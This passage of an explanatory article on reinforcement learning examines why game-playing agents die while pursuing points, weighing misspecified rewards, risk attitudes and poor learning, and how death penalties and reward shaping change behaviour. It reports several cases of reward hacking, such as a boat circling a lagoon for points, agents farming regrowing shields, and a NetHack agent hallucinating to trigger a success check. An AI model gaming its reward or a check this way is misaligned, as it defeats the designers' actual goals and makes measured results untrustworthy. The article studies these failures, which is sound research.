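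Dharna and colleagues add that the layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. With the targets in slightly different places, or without a lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. A designer therefore could not have found the problem just by reading the scoring rule. Their account wrongly describes CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment. OpenAI ran it on Universe, its own software for training and testing agents. The error could lead readers to wrongly assume that conventions shared by Atari studies, such as clipped rewards and a half-hour limit, applied here.

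Dharna and colleagues also report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that slowly regrow. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. The researchers had written this reward themselves instead of using the game's score, but like the scoring in CoastRunners, it repeatedly rewarded agents for hitting something that grew back. The tactic may also have put the agents' own units at greater risk, because an enemy left alive can keep shooting.

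### The NetHack Challenge

Training on points can also keep an agent away from danger. NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game that displays its world in text characters. To win, the player has to descend around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and "ascend" with it. The character has one life, and every game generates a new dungeon. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to build a program that could win the game, which no program came close to doing.

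Some programs used reinforcement learning, some followed hand-written rules, and some combined the two. The organisers ranked them by games won, then median score, then average score. No program won a game, so the median decided the order. The winning program, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points. A game that ends in ascension scores at least 12,200, and human players who ascend score 6.98 million on average.

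Many teams gave up depth in the dungeon to raise their scores. Hambro and colleagues found that some programs deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are weaker. This protected weak characters, but it probably also contributed to many deaths from hunger, because a character that does not explore soon runs out of food. In 32% of the winning program's games, the character was fainting from lack of food when the game ended.

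The score alone does not explain this caution, because descending also earns points. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the competition, reports that the early score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching new levels. But a weak character may die on a lower level and miss the small, fairly safe rewards still available above. An agent that could survive the descent would have far more to gain, as the scores of winning human players show. As in Road Runner, the agent undervalues the later part of the game because it lacks skill.

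Ranking by the median also encouraged caution. Suppose one program scores 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 in three games, and another scores 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000. Both have a median of 5,000, although the second has a much higher average. A bold strategy that occasionally reaches a great depth doesn't improve a program's rank unless it also raises the score of a typical game. The organisers assigned starting characters in rotation, and some were much weaker than others, so the teams had good reason to protect the weak ones.

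Once a game's score was comfortably above the program's median, extra points in that game didn't raise the median, so keeping the character alive no longer improved the program's result, however likely the character was to survive. Hambro and colleagues saw signs that two of the leading entries stopped playing once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. These two ended 44% and 46% of their games by quitting.

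Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels and kill monsters there. "Learned" is misleading for some of the best entries. The top three programs overall followed hand-written rules, so people had chosen their strategies. The best entry in the neural category combined a trained network for fighting with hand-written rules for exploration. The competition is therefore good evidence that a score can draw effort away from winning, but weaker evidence of how reinforcement-learning agents behave when trained on that score.

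Staying near the surface can also be sensible preparation. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) says that AutoAscend's plan is to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descend rapidly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined 3,402 games and found two patterns that fit this plan. AutoAscend spent a very long time on the first level in some games and never went much deeper, while in others it descended quickly, reaching dungeon level 11 at the deepest. In many of the games that stayed near the surface, the character may never have become strong enough to begin the rapid descent.

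A different reward does not necessarily send an agent deeper. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, who used a language model's judgements of what looked like progress in NetHack to train a separate reward model. Their agent was credited with finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. But the researchers found that it was staying on the first level and looking for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. A hallucinating character sees monsters change into other creatures at random, and the software counted a success when one beside it eventually looked like the Oracle.

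### Accepted risk, sought death, ignored damage and avoided progress

GoldDigger is the only one of the four main cases in which agents may have accepted a risk of death to score. If they did, a larger penalty for dying should make them attack less often, but it would not prevent deaths caused by random moves or by getting stuck. Agents in Road Runner sought death because it gave them another chance at easy points. A penalty would change that behaviour only if it exceeded the value of replaying Level 1 instead of continuing.

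In CoastRunners, the agent ignored damage that lost it few or no points. A penalty for dying would not change its behaviour if the boat can burn without ending the game. The designer would have to penalize the damage itself, and even then the boat might avoid catching fire but keep circling the lagoon. In NetHack, many programs avoided progress because the deeper levels were dangerous. A larger penalty for dying would give an agent another reason to stay near the surface.

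## Is the reward at fault, or the attitude to risk, or the learning?

A character that dies while reaching for points looks the same on screen whatever the cause. The reward may favour a policy that dies often. The agent may have taken a gamble that raises the score on average, and lost. Or it may never have learned that the monster was dangerous. A designer needs to know which of these happened, because a new reward won't help an agent that can't recognise danger, and more training can increase deaths if the reward favours a policy that dies often.

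### What makes a reward misspecified

A reward is misspecified when the policy that earns the most of it is not the behaviour the designer wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test games on a grid. Each game has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The paper calls a game a specification problem when the two functions differ. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which gives the same games to language models, contrasts specification problems with robustness problems, in which the agent has to keep performing well when conditions change. The two functions are identical in a robustness problem, so the reward is not at fault if the agent dies.

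*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks policies differently from the designer. A score that ranks two bad players in the wrong order would be misspecified, even if it puts the best player first and no trained agent would play like either of the bad ones. The looser definition is more useful here because the top of the ranking matters most in explaining why well-trained agents die.

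### The case against the score

The argument that a game's score is a misspecified reward has four premises:

1. The designer wants the character to survive, or to win.
2. The reward counts only points.
3. Some policy earns more points than the one the designer wants, while dying more often.
4. A successful learner finds that policy.

The first three are enough to show that the reward is misspecified, even if no agent ever exploits it, but the fourth is needed to explain why actual agents die.

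Sometimes a high score matters more than survival. In an arcade game it may be the only goal, so a player who dies with a record score has done well. In the competition that included GoldDigger, average score was the first criterion, so dying for points was a fault only if it lowered the average.

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, built small games whose scoring tempts players away from the best policy. On the first level of one game, DeceptiZelda, one path leads to a quick win worth 2 points and another leads past moving enemies to an exit worth 10. They defined the dangerous path as the rational one, and the planning programs they tested completed it in only 4 of 360 runs. A designer who mainly wanted the character to survive would have defined the quick win as rational. The intended goal is clearer in other games. OpenAI expected its CoastRunners agent to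 race, and the aim of NetHack is to ascend.

The second premise is true of a pure score reward, but it can mislead, because an agent that dies still loses the points it could have gone on to score. The question is whether this loss makes the agent as careful as the designer wants. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes comparing the break-even risk with the risk the people concerned would accept.

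In the invented level used earlier, the agent accepts a 3% chance of death without discounting and 34% with γ = 0.99. If the designer would accept 5%, the agent is slightly more cautious than the designer wants without discounting, so the discount factor causes the recklessness. If the designer would accept only 0.1%, because a living character matters more than points, the score is wrong as well.

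### When points and survival conflict

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a weaker condition. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the other, the rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

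J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, because it treats some unequal results as ties but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

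Skalse and colleagues proved that no such safe simplification exists once the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. Two rewards then conflict unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a game to decide which policy to follow until the end.

Suppose that points and survival never conflict, so one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. An agent could toss a biased coin at the start of each game to choose between these two. Suppose a third policy earns as many points as choosing the best policy 70% of the time, but survives only as often as choosing it 50% of the time. Choosing the best policy 60% of the time would then earn fewer points than the third policy but survive more often, so points and survival would conflict. To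 avoid this, each policy's points and survival must correspond to the same percentage, which makes the two rankings identical. The paper reaches the same conclusion for policies that can't toss a coin at the start and choose actions based only on the current state, though the proof is harder.

Skalse and colleagues showed that if a designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that never conflicts with the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. The policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a game's score is a safe proxy.

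Some conflict between points and survival is therefore almost certain. This isn't enough to establish the third premise, because the conflict may be only over how to rank two poor policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a more practical threshold. It counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some reference policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, with ordinary human play as the reference, the CoastRunners agent was reward hacking.

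The third premise has to be checked separately for each game. It holds in CoastRunners, where circling earned more points than racing. It looks doubtful in GoldDigger, where the planning program with the highest average score on Level-0 also won all its games. A well-made score can rank the best player first even if it ranks the others wrongly.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that agents that survived longer also scored more in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then measured the ordinary game score. Agents with larger neural networks generally survived much longer, and they scored more because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. A few agents instead used a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, so a reward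 for survival can be exploited too.

### Whether a better learner dies more

The fourth premise is about training. If the reward is wrong, a more capable agent should earn more of it while doing worse at what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. Under five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

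One of the traffic rewards favored high average speed rather than short journey times. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic at speed but left that car stuck. For most of the flawed rewards, the proxy was still positively correlated with the true reward, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have seen little cause for concern.

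Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards that give the right considerations the wrong weights from rewards that measure something other than the aim. Game scores can have either problem. If the designer wants both points and survival but the reward gives death too little weight, a penalty for dying can correct that. But if the designer wants the agent to win and uses points as a proxy, the penalty won't make points a measure of winning.

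Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in many small artificial problems, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, is named after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They paired each true reward with proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they generated the problems, none of which was a video game, so it isn't an estimate of how often game scores fail.

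Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward's return rises fastest in one particular direction. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and both returns rise as long as that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

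A game agent could follow a similar path. Early in training, it learns to dodge and to collect jewels, which helps it score and survive. Once it has learned the safe ways to score, it may be able to gain more points only by taking risks.

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the true reward fell less during optimisation for short-sighted agents. They measured the fall from the reward's highest point, which may never have been high for a short-sighted agent, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that steep discounting makes agents reckless.

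### Deaths from poor learning

Even if the score is exactly what the designer wants, an agent can die because it has learned badly. Anderson and colleagues observe that no game with known rules could deceive a player with unlimited computing power, because the player could examine every possible sequence of actions and choose the one with the best expected outcome. Their games deceive by exploiting the shortcuts that real programs take.

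Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained A2C agents on four of these games, including WaferThinMints. Each mint the character eats earns 1 point and fills part of a gauge shown on the character. Nine mints fill the gauge, and if the character tries to eat a tenth, it dies and loses 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down mints at random and can trap a full character so that it has to eat another. The best plan is to keep the gauge nearly empty until late in the game and then eat up to nine mints.

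This score already includes a large penalty for dying. The A2C agent averaged −6.21, so it earned less reward than an agent that avoided mints altogether, which would finish with about 0. A death leaves the score at about −11, so the A2C agent must have died in more than half of its games.

A planning program called NovelTS averaged 8.75 on the same game, close to the maximum of 9, so a high score doesn't require dying. In the earlier tests by Anderson and colleagues, 21 of 36 planning programs ate exactly nine mints and survived in all ten runs of a version without an exit. Planning programs have a great advantage here because they can simulate eating the tenth mint and detect that the character dies.

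Bontrager and colleagues attribute the A2C agent's failure to "subverted generalization", in which nine rewards in a row teach the agent that mints are good. Their recordings suggest that this explains only part of the failure. The agent ran to the room that held the first mints, ate them, and then tried to avoid mints until they trapped it. It seems to have learned that mints become dangerous, but not that it should wait before eating. Its training also stopped too early. On the other games, the agents usually settled on a policy within two million frames, but on this one they were still changing after five million.

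This evidence may be flawed because the agent's rewards may have been clipped. Bontrager and colleagues used the training setup developed for Atari games, which usually includes reward clipping, and they don't mention whether they switched it off. Clipping would have reduced the 20-point loss to 1 point. Eating nine mints at once and dying later would then give a return of about 8, so the agent's behaviour would have been nearly optimal for the reward it received.

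Their results on another game, Invest, suggest that they did not clip rewards. The agent learned to pay a banker 3 points in return for 5 points later. Clipping would have turned this into a loss of 1 followed by a gain of 1, leaving the agent no reason to invest. Poor learning therefore remains the more likely explanation for the deaths in WaferThinMints.

Goal misgeneralisation can also occur under a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define it as the competent pursuit of an unwanted goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in new situations. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to go to the end of the level instead, because that is where the coin was in training. The WaferThinMints agent played badly even on the level it trained on, so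 its failure was simpler than goal misgeneralisation.

### Gambles that pay on average

An agent may also have the right reward and estimate the danger accurately, yet still fail more often than its designer would like. Training on the average return doesn't favor consistent results over erratic ones with the same average.

Diplodocus, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, is an example of this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained it to play the version without messages between players (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six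 human players. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27% of the available score, compared with 14% for an equal share.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, described some of Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues. As Germany, it built fleets for an attack on Scandinavia and left its western border weak, a plan that depended on France not attacking. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland and later retook it. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could raise their average by playing this way, but dislikes the thought of throwing away a game that would otherwise have gone well.

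Diplodocus was trained to maximize its average score, regardless of how much its results vary. Zijlstra also wants a high score, but would accept a lower average for more consistent results. Dharna and colleagues relate this difference to research showing that people often give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and conclude that agents trained on expected reward can look "uncomfortably risky" to experts.

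Bakhtin and colleagues asked three other experts to review games without telling them which agent had played, and the experts disagreed about whether the risks were good ones. One called the version Diplodocus-Low exceptional but thought it "goes for broke a bit too much" for tournaments, adding that it was playing to its own scoring system, not a tournament's. Another called it very weak because it often left its own position for adventures that generally failed. The third thought it very strong. The agent's average score of 26% in the tournament supports the favourable reviews, but the standard error of 4 percentage points is too large to show that it was better than the best human players.

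The scoring rule also encourages gambling. Suppose a player holds 4 centres and five rivals hold 6 each. The player's score is 4²/(4² + 5 × 6²) = 16/196, or about 8%. With 8 centres, the score would be about 32% if the rivals shared the losses equally, so an even chance of doubling to 8 or losing everything is worth about 16% on average. Under another common rule, all survivors of a draw share the score equally, and the player would average about 17% by staying put and about 8% by gambling. Some of what looks like a taste for risk may therefore come from the reward.

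Yet the reward did not require dangerous play. The expert who found Diplodocus-Low too aggressive called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring", though both versions had the same scoring rule and almost the same average score. When safe and dangerous styles have equal average scores, training on the average doesn't favour either, so a designer who wants safe play has to encourage it in some other way.

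Rewriting the reward may not be enough, and the training objective may also need to change. Most rewards in reinforcement learning depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) found that such rewards can't express most tasks in which the designer cares about risk as well as the average result.

### A test that separates the causes

The first step in the test is to find out how often an agent following the best policy for the existing reward dies. In a small game, a researcher can compute this policy exactly by working backwards from the final step. In a larger one, a strong planning program or the best of several long training runs can approximate it. If the trained agent dies much more often and earns less reward than an agent following this policy, its learning is at fault. The WaferThinMints agent fits this description when compared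 with NovelTS.

The next step is to retrain the agent with only the reward changed, for example with a larger penalty for dying or a reward for winning. The algorithm, network, discount factor, handling of lives and amount of training must stay the same, and the researcher needs several runs because results vary by chance. The researcher then compares the number of deaths and the average performance on the designer's actual goal.

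| Cause of the deaths | Best policy for the original reward | More training on the original reward | Retraining with a costlier death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong | Dies often | Deaths stay high or rise | Deaths fall and the designer's average result improves |
| Only the average counts | Dies sometimes, in return for a good average | Deaths level off | Deaths fall, but the designer's average result gets no better and may get worse |
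| The agent has not learned the danger | Seldom dies | Deaths usually fall | Deaths change little |

A larger penalty for dying should reduce deaths whether the reward or the attitude to risk was wrong, so the last column is needed to tell the two apart. If the designer wants wins and the new agent wins more often, the old reward was wrong. If the new agent does slightly worse on average but the designer prefers it for its consistency, as Zijlstra might, the designer was objecting to the risk.

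The discount factor needs to be tested separately from the reward, because it changes how much risk the agent accepts even when the reward stays the same. If a researcher changed both at once and the agent died less often, they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

Training the agent for longer doesn't always show whether the reward or the learning is at fault, either. In Flower, another game that Bontrager and colleagues used, flowers grow in value from 0 to 10 points if the player leaves them alone. The agent's score dropped as it became faster at collecting them, because it no longer gave them time to grow. The learning was at fault, even though the problem got worse with training. The agent's reward helps to tell the two faults apart, because it fell in Flower, whereas an agent exploiting a wrong reward earns more of it.

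A new reward can also be harder to learn from, as a reward given only for winning often is. The researcher therefore has to compare the retrained agent with the best policy for the new reward too. If that policy rarely leads to death but the agent still dies often, the agent either never learned about the danger or forgot what it had learned, as in catastrophic forgetting.

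## Adding a penalty for dying

The simplest way to penalize death more heavily is to subtract a fixed number of points, D, from the reward when the character dies. The agent then loses D as well as the points it would have collected had it survived.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose again that an attack kills the character with probability p and otherwise earns g points. With the penalty, attacking gives the higher average return when

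(1 − p)(g + γV) − pD > γV

and the break-even death risk becomes

p* = g / (g + γV + D)

A designer who wants the agent to accept a risk of at most p₀ can rearrange this to find the penalty:

D = g(1 − p₀)/p₀ − γV

In the invented level used earlier, the monster is worth 5 points and γV is 9.9 when γ = 0.99. To keep the agent from accepting more than a 1% risk of dying, the penalty must be 5 × 99 − 9.9, or about 485 points. That is nearly a hundred times the monster's value and more than three times the total value of the level's jewels. The table gives the penalty for other risk limits, assuming that the agent can collect the jewels without danger.

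| Highest acceptable risk | Penalty with γ = 0.99 | Penalty without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | None needed |
| 5% | 85 | None needed |
| 1% | 485 | 345 |
| 0.1% | 4,985 | 4,845 |

Discounting makes a large difference in the upper rows but very little in the last row, where the penalty is far bigger than any future points the agent could lose.

A fixed penalty subtracts the same number of points for every death, so the risk the agent accepts still depends on how many points it could gain. With D at 485, the agent accepts a 1% risk for 5 points, but about 9% for a 50-point monster. The limit also applies to each attack separately. If 15 monsters appear during the level and each attack carries a risk just under 1%, the agent attacks all of them and has about a 14% chance of dying. To keep the risk for the whole level near 1%, the designer would need a penalty of about 7,500.

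The penalty doesn't work if the designer clips rewards after subtracting it, as the clipped example showed. The designer could instead clip the game's own rewards first, but reaching 1% would then take a penalty of about 89 when every other reward is at most 1. That would bring back the differences in scale that clipping was meant to remove.

In a game with spare lives, the penalty must also offset anything the agent gains by starting again. In the earlier example, the character could expect 2 more points by going on and 10 after dying, so a penalty of 8 is enough to remove the advantage of dying.

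### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The formula needs a value for p₀, and a designer may have no idea what risk the current reward already encourages. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* has a method for reading it off the reward, which also works for choices more complicated than a single attack. The designer describes three outcomes: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. They then add up the rewards in each. If the three returns are G_safe, G_win and G_lose, the reward makes the gamble and the default equally good when the chance of failure is

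p = (G_win − G_safe) / (G_win − G_lose)

In the paper's video-game example, suppose finishing the level at once gives 100 points, a successful search for more points gives 120, and dying gives 0. Searching then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of dying is below 20/120, or about 17%. Lowering that threshold to 1% would require a penalty of 1,880 points for dying.

To find out what risk people would accept, a game designer could record how often skilled players die going for the same prize, although those players may also be chasing points.

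The paper calculates returns without discounting because it treats discounting as part of the learning method, not the task. But discounting can raise the accepted risk tenfold, as it does in the invented level, so a designer who wants to predict how a trained agent will behave should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training.

In practice, few designers seem to calculate the penalty. For the paper, researchers were asked how they had arrived at their published driving rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove well enough. The paper warns that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training the designer used. This is a danger for a death penalty because V grows as the agent gets better at the game, and so does the amount it stands to lose by dying.

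### Penalties meant to rule out avoidable deaths

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid death altogether. They studied tasks with no randomness, in which the designer lists the unsafe states. A state that isn't on the list may still be doomed, meaning that the agent can no longer avoid an unsafe state, as when a car hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. They assume that an agent that enters a doomed state will reach an unsafe one within H steps.

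Their calculation compares the best doomed future with the worst safe one. The doomed agent might earn the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and then lose C points on every step for ever. The safe agent might earn only the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

A penalty of C on every step from death onward is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at death. With rewards between 0 and 5 and γ = 0.99, the single penalty comes to about 5 points if death follows on the next step, 53 if it can take ten steps, and 866 if it can take a hundred. The penalty has to grow with the delay because the agent can keep scoring until it dies and because discounting shrinks later losses.

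*Safe Value Functions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, proving that when the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every best policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The result also holds when failure doesn't end the process, as when a character loses one of several lives, but the threshold is then higher.

When death follows within a few steps, a much smaller penalty is enough than the 485 points in the invented level, because the bad action is certain to kill. A monster that kills only occasionally needs a larger penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allowed for chance in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and dying ends the episode. Their penalty is

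(r_max − r_min) × T / c

where T is the longest average time any policy takes to end the episode. The last term, c, measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is based on the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. If that difference is tiny, the penalty has to be huge before it affects the agent's choice.

They illustrate this with a short chain of states in which the agent loses 1 point per step. The goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the agent loses only the usual 1 point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy is to go straight there, because reaching the goal would lose 2 points. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2 points, going to the goal is better.

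Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that every smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. That claim is too strong, because if the safe route already earns the most points, the agent will take it without any penalty.

Their definition of safety may also be too strict for a game designer. A policy counts as safe only if it has the lowest possible chance of dying, no matter how many points it gives up, and the researchers acknowledge that their agents became very risk-averse. In a small grid with a lava square, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed training. Their algorithm therefore estimates the penalty during training, from the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has predicted so far.

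### Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

Designers also add rewards to guide an agent towards good play, a practice called reward shaping, but the agent can learn to collect these rewards without achieving the goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward each time it headed towards the goal.

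Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The theorem is that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round. Adding up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps makes the reason clear:

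[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over an episode of N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. If the final state has a potential of zero, the first term disappears, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

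Under this rule, the cyclist would have gained nothing by circling, because it would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent chooses the ending with a reward of 0. Setting both potentials to zero solves the problem. Grześ points out that the same rule applies wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another.

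This condition undermines shaping as a way to keep a character alive. Suppose a designer gives every position next to a monster a potential of −20 and every other position zero. The agent then loses 19.8 points when it steps next to the monster and gains 20 when it steps away. But death is a final state with a potential of zero, so the agent also gains 20 if the monster kills it, which cancels the whole penalty for stepping next to the monster.

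The designer could break the rule and give death a potential of −D. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) would then remain and act as a penalty for dying, discounted to the time of death. A death penalty can repair a misspecified score only because it falls outside the theorem. If the best policy for the score risks the character's life, it will still do so under any shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the potential-based form is necessary. Any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Forbes and Wang (2025) have since gone beyond this form with a method that adjusts the bonuses agents get for exploring, so that the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions while the set of best policies stays the same. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which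 points are very rare. Like potential-based shaping, the method can't correct the score, because it is designed to preserve the policies that earn the highest score.

Shaping can still speed up learning, and Ng and colleagues reported that it greatly reduced training time. In one of their tasks, the agent had to reach the opposite corner of a grid, lost 1 point per step, and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. They set the potential at each position to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the return from there. Klassen notes that if the potential exactly equals the best achievable return, the best return in the shaped task is zero from every position, so the agent has almost nothing left to work out about the future.

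Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. In effect, shaping only gives the agent a better first guess. A designer can use a death penalty to change which policy is best and add shaping to help the agent find that policy.

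### Penalties that make an agent hide

If the penalty is too large, the agent may do best by giving up on points. Suppose that in the invented level the character is always in some danger while collecting jewels, but can hide in a safe corner that has no jewels. Collecting earns 0.1 points a step on average. With a penalty of 485, hiding becomes better once the chance of death while collecting exceeds about 0.02% a step, or one death in 4,850 steps.

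This follows from the penalty the designer set. At a 0.02% risk of dying per step, the 50 steps needed to collect 5 points carry a total risk of about 1%, the same risk the penalty allowed for a 5-point monster. The penalty applies to every danger in the level, though the designer may have had only the monster in mind.

*Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) describes agents that behaved this way in a grid-based shooting game. The researchers first set a penalty of 400 for getting shot, and the agent learned to stay behind mountains that blocked bullets instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty to 200 produced a policy they considered more balanced. A penalty for pulling the trigger without ammunition caused a similar problem. When it was too high, the agent stopped shooting altogether, so the researchers reduced it to 10.

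Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, could not find a good value for a penalty on using ammunition in Doom, a first-person shooter. Their early agents fired constantly on the chance of hitting something. With a small penalty they kept firing, and with a large one they never fired.

Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not detect enemies accurately. An agent that can't tell whether an enemy is in front of it has to judge firing by its average result. It will fire all the time if that average stays positive after a penalty, and never if the penalty makes it negative. They solved the problem by training the network to recognise enemies as well as to estimate returns, which improved its play dramatically. A penalty for dying has the same problem if an agent can't tell a dangerous monster from a harmless one, because a larger penalty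 may only make it stop attacking both.

The final Doom agent still relied on several hand-made rewards. The game's score was the number of enemies killed minus the number of suicides, so a death at an enemy's hands didn't lower it. The network used for fighting received:

- a positive reward for kills and a negative one for suicides
- a positive reward for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition
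- a negative reward for losing health, whether to enemies or by walking on lava
- a negative reward for shooting or losing ammunition.

A second network, which explored when no enemy was in sight, received a reward for picking up items, a penalty for walking on lava, and a small reward for the distance it covered. Lample and Chaplot found that the distance reward helped the agent explore and kept it from turning in circles. Using two networks also reduced "camping", or staying in one place and waiting for enemies, which they had seen in agents with a single network.

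These terms can change the best policy as well as speed up learning. The penalty for losing health gives the agent a reason, absent from the score, to avoid damage, which may be an improvement. But the reward for picking up a health pack must not exceed the penalty for losing the same amount of health, or the agent could gain reward by walking on lava and then healing itself. A potential based on health would prevent this, since the penalty for losing health and the reward for recovering it would cancel out.

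An agent can also become too cautious because it hasn't yet learned to play well. *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa* (2007) describes this in a card game where players stake chips and can sit out a hand. The learning agent lost chips at first and soon stopped playing. After forty hands it tried a few more, lost again and stopped for good. Its designers called this "cowardice". Sitting out was reasonable for such a weak player, but it kept the agent from improving. More random play made the agent too erratic, so the designers instead forced it to play its first 200 hands.

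*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses the same trap as an objection to heavy collision penalties. A car that drives badly may correctly learn that driving is too dangerous for it and stay still. The paper's answer is to leave the final penalty at the level people would want and change the training. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. In the invented level, a beginner with a 1% chance of dying on each step would earn 0.1 points a step but lose an average of 4.85 to the full penalty. With a penalty of 5, it would lose only 0.05 on average, so it would still have a reason to leave the corner and practise.

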